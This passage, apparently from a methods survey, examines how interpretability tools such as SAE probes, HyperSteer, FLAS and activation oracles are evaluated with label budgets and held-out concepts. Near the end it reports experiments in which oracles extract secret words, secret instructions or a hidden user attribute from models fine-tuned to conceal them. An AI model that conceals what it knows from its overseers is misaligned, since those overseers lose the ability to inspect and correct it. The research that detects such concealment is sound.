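The detector uses 50 machine-written examples and no human labels. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested it on ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of the larger Gemma model. They compared it with the SAE latent whose description defines the concept, and with an activation oracle, a copy of Gemma fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The table gives the mean ROC AUC:

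| Detector | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE latent | 0.704 | 0.693 |

For this detector, the agent uses only sentences it wrote, although the paper's title suggests retrieval. The agent can search a database of 26 million activations for other tasks, but here the database only supplies an average activation, which is subtracted from every vector. This shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The result is therefore evidence for self-written examples, not for retrieval.

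The experiment is also small. The ten concepts have only 48 hard negatives in total, about five each, so misjudging one text can lower a concept's score on hard negatives by up to 0.2. GPT-4o mini wrote both the agent's sentences and much of the test set, so both may reflect an idea of each concept that a person would not share. And if anyone chose 25 pairs by comparing scores on these ten concepts, the test labels would have to be counted too.

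Even so, the detector's score is close to what can be achieved with labels. Difference-in-means with AxBench's 144 examples scores 0.921 at the same layer, averaged over all 500 concepts. The agent's directions also steer better than the SAE's, scoring 0.20 against 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, but both scores are very low. They are also somewhat inflated, because Balasubramanian and Feizi picked the best strength for each concept on the same outputs they used for the reported scores.

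### The baseline at zero human labels

If a language model can use a description to build a detector or replace one, the baseline for a label-budget curve is the score it reaches without labels, rather than chance. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the experimenter should draw this baseline as a horizontal line and treat any result below it as a failure to make good use of labels.

This can change which method looks best. In the invented example of methods A and B, A leads until about 40 labels, where both score roughly 0.787. If a prompted model scores 0.80 without labels, A leads only where both methods score below that baseline. B passes the baseline at about 49 labels and A at 64, so B needs fewer labels to become useful.

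On AxBench, a prompted language model sets a high baseline, with a mean ROC AUC of 0.943 on the concepts from the layer that Balasubramanian and Feizi used. This is better than their agent's detector. The dense probe and difference-in-means also count as using zero human labels there, because no person labeled their 144 examples. AxBench therefore compares different ways of using a language model, and provides little evidence about how much human labeling a method saves.

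On other tasks, matching a prompted model can take many labels. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) trained small language models on growing numbers of examples until they matched the best prompted model. This took 30 to 40 labels on four tasks with several classes, but about 350 on three yes-or-no tasks and 4,250 on a fourth yes-or-no task. Concept detection is also a yes-or-no task. Probes may need fewer labels than these fine-tuned models did, but today's prompted models are also much stronger than those of 2024.

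The prompted model can also use labels, so a flat line understates its accuracy. In Bodner's study, adding labeled examples to the prompt raised one model's accuracy by 3.1 points when only five per class were available. A complete comparison would include the prompted model's own curve.

Researchers also have to make sure that a zero-label baseline uses no labels. Perez and colleagues found that the prompts for CLIP, an image model known for recognizing objects without task-specific training, had been tuned on the 1.28 million labeled images in ImageNet's training set. This tuning alone raised CLIP's accuracy by 5%.

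### Where human labels are still scarce

None of this makes label budgets pointless. It means they matter for concepts that a language model cannot cheaply supply or judge.

One such case is a rare concept that needs real examples. If one text in a hundred shows the concept, someone has to read about 200 texts to find two positives. A balanced set of four labels then takes about 200 judgments, and the horizontal axis should count all of them if the aim is to measure effort. An experimenter who draws balanced subsets from a fully labeled dataset therefore gives every method positives that a practitioner would have to search for.

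Generated examples can also be too unrealistic. Goodfire's dense probes lost much of their performance when they were moved from machine-written messages to real ones, so a few real labels might have been more useful than thousands of synthetic ones. Bodner's study includes four machine-written datasets, and he warns that such texts may be cleaner than real ones, especially since he dropped those on which the labeling models could not agree. A detector can perform very well on texts like these but poorly on ambiguous ones.

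Some concepts also concern the model's internal state more than the text. A language model can easily write a false sentence, but that doesn't show what happens inside Gemma when Gemma is being dishonest. To get examples of that, someone has to find cases where Gemma said something false and establish that it knew the truth.

Finally, judging examples can be expensive even when they are plentiful, as with tissue images that only a pathologist can interpret. Cheaper labels of lower quality can do more harm than good. When Bodner gave 30% of the examples wrong but plausible labels, six other models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than with clean examples, and four did worse than with no examples.

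For any of these concepts, a curve needs an axis that measures the scarce resource, with everything else listed beside it. The table below does this for four detectors, where $n$ is the label budget. Any labels of the test concept used to choose a layer would add to the total in every column.

| What it uses | Dense probe | SAE probe | Latent chosen by description | Agent-written detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
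| Labels for fitting | Set every weight | Pick the latents and set their weights | None | 50 machine-written sentences |
| Labels for tuning | Set the regularization | Set the regularization and number of latents | None | None, if the number of pairs is fixed in advance |
| Description of the concept | Guides the labelers | Guides the labelers | Guides the search for a latent | Guides the writing |
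| Other language-model work | None | None | One description per latent | None |
| Unlabeled text | None | Trains the SAE | Trains the SAE | None |
| Human labels, if people label the examples | $n$ | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Human and machine labels together | $n$ | $n$ | 0 | 50 |

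## How a held-out-concept test is run

A held-out-concept test hides the test concepts until the method is final, so researchers can't tune the method to them. Otherwise, they might try five layers, three dictionaries and a dozen steering strengths, then publish whichever combination scored best. A label budget doesn't prevent this tuning, because it limits only what the method can learn about each concept.

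### A precedent in computer vision

The idea of combining unseen tasks with a cap on labels comes from research on images. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, wanted to compare ways of pretraining an image model. They defined a good representation as one that can solve many unseen tasks with few labels. For a method $A$ with $n$ labels per task, the score is

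$$\text{SCORE}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P}\ \mathcal{E}_T\bigl[A(D_T^n)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is a task drawn from a distribution $P$, and $D_T^n$ is a set of $n$ labeled examples of it. The method uses these examples to produce the classifier $A(D_T^n)$, and $\mathcal{E}_T$ measures how well that classifier does on the task. If each task is a concept, this is the score in a held-out-concept test, and plotting it for several values of $n$ gives a label-budget curve for new concepts.

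The benchmark has 19 tasks, such as recognizing flowers, finding cancer in microscope images and judging the distance to the nearest car. In its main version, researchers get 1,000 labeled images per task. Zhai and colleagues suggest using 800 for training and 200 for validation, but allow any other use of the 1,000. They forbid pretraining on the test tasks, even on the images without their labels. Researchers may tune a method separately for each task, but they must search the same settings for every task. In the main study, these were two learning rates and two training schedules.

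Most of this also applies to concepts. Researchers should not train an SAE on the test texts, even without labels. A method may adapt to each concept as long as it adapts to all of them in the same way.

However, the 19 tasks are public. They are unseen only in that the model has not trained on them. Researchers can still gradually adapt their methods to these tasks, which Zhai and colleagues call meta-overfitting. Ideally, they would draw a new task for every evaluation, but real vision tasks cost too much to collect.

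### The procedure

Concepts are cheaper, so a stricter version is practical:

1. An experimenter who did not develop any of the methods draws test concepts at random from a list, prepares a description and labeled examples of each, and keeps them secret.
2. The developers build and tune their methods on other concepts, as freely as they like.
3. The developers freeze their methods by handing over the finished code.
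4. The experimenter reveals a description of each test concept, a few labeled examples, or both, and gives every method the same material.
5. The code runs without further human decisions. It may compute activations, fit weights, search a dictionary and cross-validate, all within the label budget.
6. The experimenter scores every concept, including any for which a method found nothing useful.

Freezing a method does not require the same settings for every concept. Developers can fix either a value or a rule for choosing one:

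| Choice | Example of a fixed value | Example of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 20 | Best of layers 10, 20 and 30 by cross-validation |
| Dictionary | One particular SAE | Best of three SAE sizes by cross-validation |
| Latent | Impossible before the reveal | Highest ROC AUC on the revealed examples |
| Steering strength | One strength for all concepts | Best of 14 strengths on five graded instructions |

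A rule like those in the last column uses labels, which count toward the budget. A fixed value needs no labels but may work poorly for some concepts.

Which methods can be tested depends on whether the experimenter provides a description of the concept or examples of it. A description is enough to prompt a model or search through the descriptions of latents, but a dense probe can't be fitted without examples. A dense probe and SAE-A can both run on examples alone. Results from the two conditions should be reported in separate tables, since a method that does well from descriptions may gain little from examples.

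### Where the concepts come from

AxBench tests SAEs on concepts that Wu and colleagues took from the website Neuronpedia. These concepts are descriptions of the same SAEs' latents, so they are not independent of the SAEs being tested.

This could bias the results in either direction. It helps the SAE because a concept its dictionary missed is unlikely to be on the list. It hurts the SAE when a description is wrong, because the latent is then tested on a concept it does not represent. The second effect seems to have mattered more on AxBench, since the same dictionaries did much better when the latents were chosen using labels.

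The source of the concepts also limits what an average over them means. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions tend to be about particular tokens and to miss more abstract ideas. One of their concepts is "references to rental services and associated equipment", which few people would think to ask for. A test of generality should draw on a list compiled for another purpose, such as the tags on a forum or the subject headings in a library.

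### New examples, new concepts and near-copies

AxBench's main detection test uses new examples of known concepts, so a probe trained on some texts about baseball has to recognize other texts about it. In a held-out-concept test, the concept of baseball would itself be new to the method.

The difference between testing on new instructions and testing on new concepts is clearest for methods that train on many concepts at once. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network called FLAS on about 16,000 AxBench concepts. Given a description of a concept, FLAS changes a model's activations so that the output includes that concept. They report one score for training concepts and another for new concepts, both with new instructions, and only the second is evidence that FLAS generalizes to concepts outside its training set.

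AxBench's held-out list was not public, so Jin and colleagues made their own split. They removed 500 concepts at random before training, picked 100 of those for most of their tests, and published the list.

Random splits are a weaker test when the concept list contains near-copies, because a method could do well on a held-out concept by treating it as a near-copy from the training set. Wu and colleagues show a cluster of five concepts about errors in code, including "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". If researchers hold out 500 of 16,000 concepts at random, a held-out concept's near-copy has a 97% chance of staying in the training set. If the concept has four near-copies, as in this cluster, at least one is almost certain to stay.

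When a held-out concept closely resembles a training concept, information about the test reaches the method during training, which is a form of leakage. To reduce it, the experimenter can group similar concepts and hold out whole groups. The experimenter can also plot each held-out concept's score against its similarity to the nearest training concept. If the score falls steeply as similarity decreases, the method probably relies on close neighbors.

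There is no sharp line between a near-copy and a merely related concept, and even distantly related concepts can help. Zhai and colleagues found that pretraining on labeled photographs from ImageNet helped most on tasks that used ordinary photographs. This pattern is visible because they report separate averages for ordinary photographs, specialist images and tasks about the structure of a scene. Concept tests could likewise report separate averages for, say, prose, code and mathematics.

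Methods that don't train across concepts, such as difference-in-means, can't exploit near-copies in this way. For them, leakage comes mainly from researchers choosing settings after seeing results on the test concepts. Wu and colleagues tuned their methods on ten concepts that overlap with the 500 test concepts. Those ten make up only 2% of the average, so the direct effect is probably small, but the overlap would have been easy to avoid.

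### Freezing the steering strength

FLAS has a setting called flow time, which works much like a steering strength. Jin and colleagues set it to 2 for every concept. This is a harder test than choosing a strength for each concept, as AxBench does, and it needs no graded texts.

But a single setting counts as frozen only if researchers chose it before seeing results on the test concepts. Jin and colleagues also scored held-out concepts at flow times from 0.5 to 4, and used the same 100 concepts to compare layers and other design choices. Steering scored slightly higher at layer 10 than at layer 20, yet their main results use layer 20. This suggests they did not just pick whatever scored best on the test concepts, though a dated record of their choices would be stronger evidence.

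### When the method picks its own concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched SAE latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, tuned their procedure more carefully than most. They tuned it on layer 32 of the larger Gemma model, using seven forums on subjects such as law and physics. They did not use layer 17 or four other forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) for tuning. The results were broadly similar across forums, so the settings do not seem to be specific to the tuning forums. The settings transferred less well to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with its own SAEs.

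For each forum, the last step measures how well every latent predicts every tag. It discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seem unlikely to affect the output, then keeps the 50 best remaining pairs of a latent and a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with only those pairs. This changes what the scores mean because, although the tags from the cooking forum were new, the procedure being tested determined which of them were used.

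If $s(c)$ is the steering score for concept $c$, they estimated the first of these averages, and a held-out-concept test estimates the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(c) \mid c \text{ is among the best matches}\bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(c)\bigr]$$

The average score on the best-matched tags can be much higher than the average over all tags. Suppose a forum has 400 tags, and steering averages 0.6 on the 50 best-matched tags and 0.1 on the other 350. The average over all 400 is only about 0.16.

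The first average is useful to someone exploring a dictionary, because it shows whether a latent that predicts a tag can also produce it. This was much of what Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to know, and their result is encouraging. Someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept needs the second average, because that concept may not be among the 50 best matches.

Their own comparisons suggest that selection raised the scores. The selected latents steered better than random ones, even when both kept their original automatic descriptions. Prompting also did better on the selected tags than on random descriptions, so the tags were probably easier for every method. That weakens the comparison with LoRA, which was scored on AxBench's concepts and might also have done better on the tags.

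They also tried 20 steering strengths for each pair, with 20 graded outputs at each strength. Cross-validation kept the choice of strength from inflating the scores, but 400 graded outputs per pair is a lot of supervision.

The same data could support a proper held-out-concept test. Before running the procedure, the experimenter would draw 50 tags at random from an unused forum. The procedure would then search for a latent for each tag. If it found none for a tag, that tag would stay in the average with the unsteered output's score, which would usually be close to zero.

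### How many concepts a test needs

Testing a claim about new concepts requires a sample of concepts, and extra texts about the same few concepts are a poor substitute. If a method finds a bad direction for baseball, all ten of its baseball outputs will be worse, so they provide much less evidence than ten outputs on different concepts.

With $m$ concepts and $k$ texts for each, the standard error of the average score is

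$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_t^2/k}{m}}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the concepts' true average scores and $\sigma_t$ is the typical standard deviation among texts for one concept. More texts per concept reduce only the second term, while more concepts reduce both.

Jin and colleagues report enough detail to estimate these numbers for FLAS. In one run with 100 concepts and ten texts each, $\sigma_t$ was about 0.43 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The measured averages for the concepts had a standard deviation of 0.241. Subtracting the part due to having only ten texts leaves a $\sigma_c$ of about 0.20. An experimenter who can afford to grade 1,000 texts could then expect these standard errors:

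| Concepts | Texts per concept | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 |

Treating the 1,000 texts as independent would give about 0.016 in every row, which is four times too small for ten concepts.

Jin and colleagues also tested FLAS on all 500 of their held-out concepts. The standard deviation across concepts was 0.221, so the standard error was $0.221/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.010, compared with 0.022 for 100 concepts. They calculate that the average for a random 100 of the 500 will usually be within 0.038 of the average for all 500. For a claim about concepts beyond those 500, the margin should be slightly wider, about 0.043, because the 500 are themselves a sample.

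As a further check, they report averages from 0.994 to 1.023 for five sets of 100 concepts. They say these sets split the 500 concepts into disjoint parts, but that can't be right, because the five averages have a mean of 1.010 and the average for all 500 is 1.003. The sets probably overlap, which makes the agreement between their averages slightly less reassuring.

Comparing methods on the same concepts makes small differences easier to detect, just as using the same labeled examples does in a label-budget curve. Removing one component of FLAS lowered its score by 0.046. Testing the two versions on separate sets of 100 concepts would have given the difference a standard error of about 0.034, and the drop could easily have been chance. Testing them on the same concepts reduced the standard error to about 0.021. Jin and colleagues could not make this kind of comparison with most rival methods,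 including HyperSteer, an earlier system that also steers from descriptions, because they copied those methods' scores from other papers.

Near-duplicate concepts in the test set make all these standard errors too small. Resampling whole groups of similar concepts would correct for this, and the same method would work for the similar tasks among the 113 datasets.

### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

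Even a well-hidden test becomes less reliable when researchers use its scores to improve their methods. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how unreliable a test can become, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random variables each, labeled them at random, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set.

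An imaginary analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout set too. The analyst combined the 500 best variables into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout set. Its accuracy there was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Each variable had passed the holdout check partly by luck, and combining the variables added up their chance correlations with the label.

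Concept tests can become less reliable with reuse in the same way. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a method on the same 100 concepts and publishes the best. If any two versions differ by chance about as much as the two versions of FLAS would, the winner's score will be about 0.03 too high. Jin and colleagues compared FLAS with 14 variants on one set of 100 concepts, which is reasonable for studying its design. But anyone who uses their published list of concepts to improve FLAS will need other concepts for a final test.

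Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that lets an analyst keep using the same holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the quantity's averages on the training and holdout sets are close, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns little about the holdout set. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program returns no more results.

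A reusable holdout works best when the set is large. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the set's size. By that rule, 500 concepts allow about 1/400 as many uses as 10,000 examples. The formal guarantee requires even more data, about a million examples for ten checks with a budget of one and answers within 0.1 of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting in their experiment with looser settings, but a few hundred concepts are probably still too few.

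A simpler answer is to reveal each set of held-out concepts only once. Researchers can still adjust their methods as much as they like on development concepts. This avoids Hardt's fair objection that specifying a whole analysis in advance is too restrictive, since real research involves constant adjustment. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a similar division, in which a scientist explores one dataset and uses another to confirm the findings before publication.

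Before Thresholdout, the only safe approach that Dwork and colleagues knew of was to collect a new holdout set each time. Collecting new medical images is expensive, but a new set is easy to produce for any concept that a language model can write examples of. An experimenter could draw a new batch for every round of testing and publish the old one for development. Because some batches will be harder than others, the experimenter should rerun the earlier frozen methods alongside the new ones in each round.

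If GPT-4o mini writes the examples for every new batch of test concepts, researchers can gradually adapt their methods to its writing style, even if they never see a test concept in advance. The experimenter should therefore change the source of the texts from time to time, as well as the concepts.

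## What held-out-concept tests have found

When a test provides only descriptions of the test concepts, researchers cannot use dense probes or difference-in-means, but they can use a supervised system that has already learned from thousands of other concepts how to turn a description into a steering vector or an answer. Such systems have done surprisingly well on new concepts, especially at steering.

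### HyperSteer

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another one. Theirs produces steering vectors for Gemma 2. It starts as a copy of Gemma with some of the later layers removed, so it can already process English. Steering toward baseball takes four steps:

1. HyperSteer processes the description, "mentions baseball".
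2. Gemma processes the user's instruction, and HyperSteer takes in Gemma's activations at layer 20 through cross-attention, a mechanism for picking out the relevant parts of another network's activations.
3. HyperSteer converts its own activations at the last token of the description into a single vector, which depends on both the concept and the instruction.
4. The software adds this vector to Gemma's layer 20 activations at every token.

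The training data cover about 16,000 AxBench concepts. Each has 72 instructions, paired with responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept. If $x$ is an instruction, $c$ a description, $y$ the response and $\Delta(x,c)$ the steering vector, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p\bigl(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ h + \Delta(x,c)\bigr)$$

This is small when the steered Gemma would be likely to write that response. Only HyperSteer's weights change.

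Sun and colleagues then tested HyperSteer on 500 concepts that were not in its training data, with ten new instructions for each. They used AxBench's scale, the harmonic mean of the grades for concept, instruction and fluency. Each grade is 0, 1 or 2, so a text can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, an average below 1 gives a minimum for the share of texts that scored zero. An average of 0.608, for instance, means that at least 39% did.

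The grader seems about as reliable as a human rater, but neither is very reliable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 23 steering methods, cites AxBench's own check, in which five people each scored 30 texts. The grader's scores correlated at 0.58 with the human scores, and the human raters' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another.

These are the average scores on the two sizes of Gemma:

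| Method | Training examples of the test concept | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0 | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 144 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE latent, matched by its description | 0 | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The last three rows come from a different list of 500 concepts, but prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075 on that list, so the two lists are about equally hard.

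HyperSteer beat ReFT-r1, the best of AxBench's steering vectors, even though ReFT-r1 had trained on the test concept. Most of HyperSteer's advantage seems to come from fitting the vector to each instruction. Its description-only version, which like ReFT-r1 uses one vector per concept for every instruction, did worse than ReFT-r1 on the smaller model and equally well on the larger one. It is still impressive that a description can replace 144 examples on the larger model.

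Prompting did better still on new concepts, scoring 0.762 against HyperSteer's 0.608. For this baseline, GPT-4o mini turns the description into a detailed request, which goes in front of the user's instruction. The gap is considerable, though Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer as slightly behind.

They give no held-out score for SAEs, saying that prompting was the only AxBench baseline they could test this way. But an SAE latent can be picked by its description, without training examples. The SAE was not trained on either list of concepts, so its held-out scores would probably be close to the 0.151 and 0.191 in the table. This would still not be an independent test, because AxBench's concepts come from the SAEs.

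### FLAS

In May 2026, Jin and colleagues reported much higher scores for FLAS, which replaces the single vector with a short path. A small network $v$ takes the current activations, the description and the time elapsed, and computes which way the activations should move and how fast. Starting from the original activations $h_0$, FLAS takes three steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\,v\!\left(h_k,\ \frac{kT}{3},\ c\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

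where $T$ is the flow time. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the path can bend. FLAS also computes a separate path for each token, whereas HyperSteer adds the same vector to all of them. For the smaller Gemma, FLAS has about 98 million trainable weights, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion.

FLAS was trained on the same kind of data and scored 1.015 on new concepts with the 2B model and 1.113 with the 9B model. The bending path appears to matter, since a version that took only one step scored 0.837 on the 2B model. A version without the connection to the description scored 0.109, which shows that FLAS's score depends on information about the concept and not on a general improvement to the text.

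Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. On the 2B model, FLAS leads by 0.253, about ten times the standard error of its score. On the 9B model, it leads by 0.022, about one standard error if scores vary as much across concepts as on the 2B model. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers and a different list of held-out concepts, so the 9B result is better treated as a tie.

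The scale may favor trained systems over a prompted Gemma. GPT-4o mini grades the test outputs, and only the trained systems learned from responses it wrote. Sun and colleagues found that HyperSteer steered better after training on GPT-4o mini's responses than on Gemma's own. They suspect that Gemma's responses were worse or that the grader gives higher scores to text like its own.

The scale also does not measure accuracy. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the concept is "numerical references or identifiers" and the user asks why stars are hard to see from a city. FLAS's answer mentions 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damages to the environment, figures with no apparent basis. Its grades are 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. The prompted answer explains light pollution sensibly but contains no numbers, and it scores zero. Zero is the correct score for steering, but few users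 would prefer FLAS's answer.

### A second budget

HyperSteer and FLAS need no labels for a new concept, but only because they have already trained on more than a million examples of other concepts. Their label use therefore takes two numbers to describe. If $n$ is the number of labels for the test concept and $m$ is the number of training concepts, the total is

$$n + 72m$$

The label-budget curve of a dense probe varies $n$ with $m$ fixed at zero. HyperSteer and FLAS keep $n$ at zero, so their natural curve plots performance on held-out concepts against $m$.

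Both teams measured this training-concept curve. Each doubling of the number of training concepts, $m$, raised HyperSteer's score by about the same amount. FLAS improved at every step from 9 training concepts to the full set, and on the 2B model it passed the prompting score somewhere between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts. Neither curve had clearly leveled off by the end.

These curves have a complication that ordinary label-budget curves lack. AxBench's list contains many near-copies, and a larger training set is more likely to include a near-copy of any given test concept. If Jin and colleagues drew their subsets at random from the 16,000 concepts, the chances were roughly as follows:

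| Training concepts | Training examples | Chance of including one particular near-copy | Chance of including at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 648 | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 36,000 | 3% | 12% |
| 1,862 | 134,000 | 12% | 39% |
| 5,458 | 393,000 | 34% | 81% |
| 15,500 | 1.1 million | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The curve could rise because FLAS gets better at interpreting unfamiliar descriptions, or because fewer of the descriptions are unfamiliar. The standard deviation of scores across concepts fell from 0.39 with 1,862 training concepts to 0.24 with the full set, which fits the second explanation if only some test concepts had a near-copy in the smaller set. But the same drop could occur if some concepts take more training to learn. Measuring the curve again with whole groups of similar concepts held out would help separate the two explanations for its rise.

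Near-copies could also explain why FLAS does nearly as well on new concepts as on those it trained on. On the smaller model, it scored 1.015 on new concepts and 1.025 on training concepts. HyperSteer trained on a similar list, but its score fell from 0.742 on training concepts to 0.608 on new ones, so near-copies alone do not guarantee a small gap.

Cross-concept training saves labels only when someone needs many concepts. HyperSteer uses 1.15 million labels, as many as a method that uses 144 per concept would need for about 8,000 concepts. For twenty concepts, that method would need only 2,880. The difference hardly matters when a language model writes the examples, because at AxBench's prices all 1.15 million would cost less than $70. If people had to write or check them, few projects could afford that many.

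The computing costs follow a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten of its training concepts. Training ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion operations per concept. For HyperSteer, they fitted the cost per training concept, in trillions of operations, with the curve

$$f(m) = 87.7 + 1521\,e^{-0.0034m}$$

This falls below 666 at about 280 concepts. With 16,000 concepts, the total is about what ReFT-r1 would need for 2,100.

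Dictionaries contributed to these results, because the supervised systems got their varied list of training concepts from an unsupervised method. Sun and colleagues suggest collecting concepts from people instead, which would show whether the source of the concepts matters.

### Later comparisons

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested HyperSteer and FLAS under the same conditions and got a less flattering result for FLAS. Both systems trained on 500 concepts and faced new instructions about concepts from the same list, so this was not a held-out-concept test. The figures below are improvements over the unsteered model, averaged over 50 concepts:

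| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.913 |

Whether FLAS or HyperSteer does better depends on the size of the model, and both differences are small enough to be chance. More importantly, prompting beat both. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' own curve, which put FLAS below prompting with 500 training concepts, and it suggests that FLAS's advantage depends on having thousands of concepts to learn from. Yang and colleagues also used a much smaller HyperSteer, with four layers instead of the original 22 or 34.

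With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of its improvement over the unsteered model on the 2B model, while HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS 43%. On the 9B model, prompting kept 95%, HyperSteer 76% and FLAS 70%. A system can therefore generalize well to new concepts but still work less well with instructions unlike those it was trained on.

Another of their experiments measures the effect of cross-concept training at a fixed number of labels per concept. With 24 labeled examples per concept, HyperSteer improved the 9B model's score by 0.714, compared with 0.233 for ReFT-r1, 0.209 for difference-in-means and 0.171 for FLAS. HyperSteer presumably needed so few examples per concept because it could also learn from those of other concepts. FLAS could too, but it improved the score least, so sharing examples does not automatically reduce the number of labels needed.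 The steering strengths came from runs with the full 144 examples, so the true label budgets were larger than 24.

Jafari and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their system, MetaSteer, beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 1.51 with the 2B Gemma model and 1.52 with the 9B one, against 1.05 and 1.24 for prompting. MetaSteer trains one small adapter for the model's attention layers, using pairs of better and worse responses pooled across concepts. Because every concept shares this adapter, the concept's description presumably has to be part of the model's input, which would make MetaSteer similar to a model fine-tuned to obey steering prompts.

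These numbers are not comparable with FLAS's. The overall scores that Jafari and colleagues report exactly match the harmonic means of their three average grades, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages. If one text gets grades of 0, 2 and 2 and another gets 2, 2 and 2, AxBench's method gives 1.0, but the harmonic mean of the average grades is 1.5. Averaging first hides complete failures and can never produce a lower score.

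The comparison with prompting is still informative because both methods used the same formula. MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models, but in each of the three model families its lead was smaller on the larger model, falling from 0.65 to 0.23 for Llama, from 0.46 to 0.28 for Gemma, and from 0.22 to 0.06 for Qwen. FLAS's lead over prompting shrank in the same way. Larger models follow written requests better, which leaves less for a trained steering system to add. All of these models are small by current standards, so the advantage might disappear on the largest ones.

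### Reading activations by asking questions

Cross-concept training also works for detection. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. To find out whether a text mentions baseball, a researcher saves the target model's activations and gives the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each one, followed by a question such as "Is this text about baseball?" The software then adds each saved vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

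$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every saved vector the same length as the activation it is added to, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without adjustment.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions | 64,000 | Machine-written conversations |
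| Answer yes-or-no questions about a text | 336,000 | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Predict the words before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

More than half of the training therefore needed no labels.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on seven classification datasets held out from training, with tasks such as identifying a headline's topic or a text's language. The oracles did clearly better than untrained models, which were close to guessing. This agrees with Balasubramanian and Feizi's small test, where an oracle detected AxBench concepts better than SAE latents did.

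Other tests were much further from the training data. In one, 20 copies of Gemma had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had to name the word from activations in a conversation where the word never appeared. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed a secret instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. A third group of models had learned the user's gender and would not reveal it. The best earlier method for these models used SAEs, and the oracle beat it too.

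A simple method that doesn't use activations was competitive here too. It starts a sentence such as "The secret is" on the user's behalf and has the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks.

The oracles were less successful at recovering facts that fine-tuning had put into a model. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, then gave each oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its accuracy did not clearly differ between training mixtures. The oracles also answer confidently when they are wrong, because their training does not teach them to express doubt.

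Karvonen and colleagues separated the effects of variety and quantity more carefully than the steering teams did. When HyperSteer or FLAS trains on more concepts, it also trains on more examples. For one of the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. One contained only the two question-answering tasks, while 60% of the other was word prediction. The mixed set did better on most tests despite having far fewer labeled answers, and the full million examples did better still. Variety therefore helps even when the number of examples is fixed, and unlabeled text can supply some of it.

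### Blind spots behind an average

An oracle that reads most concepts well can still fail badly on one. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) studied copies of the language model Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained some oracles on activations from these copies. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became especially bad at finding "leaf", although they had expected that it might become especially good at it.

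These are the results for copies that had trained only on the secret-word game and were willing to give clues:

| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
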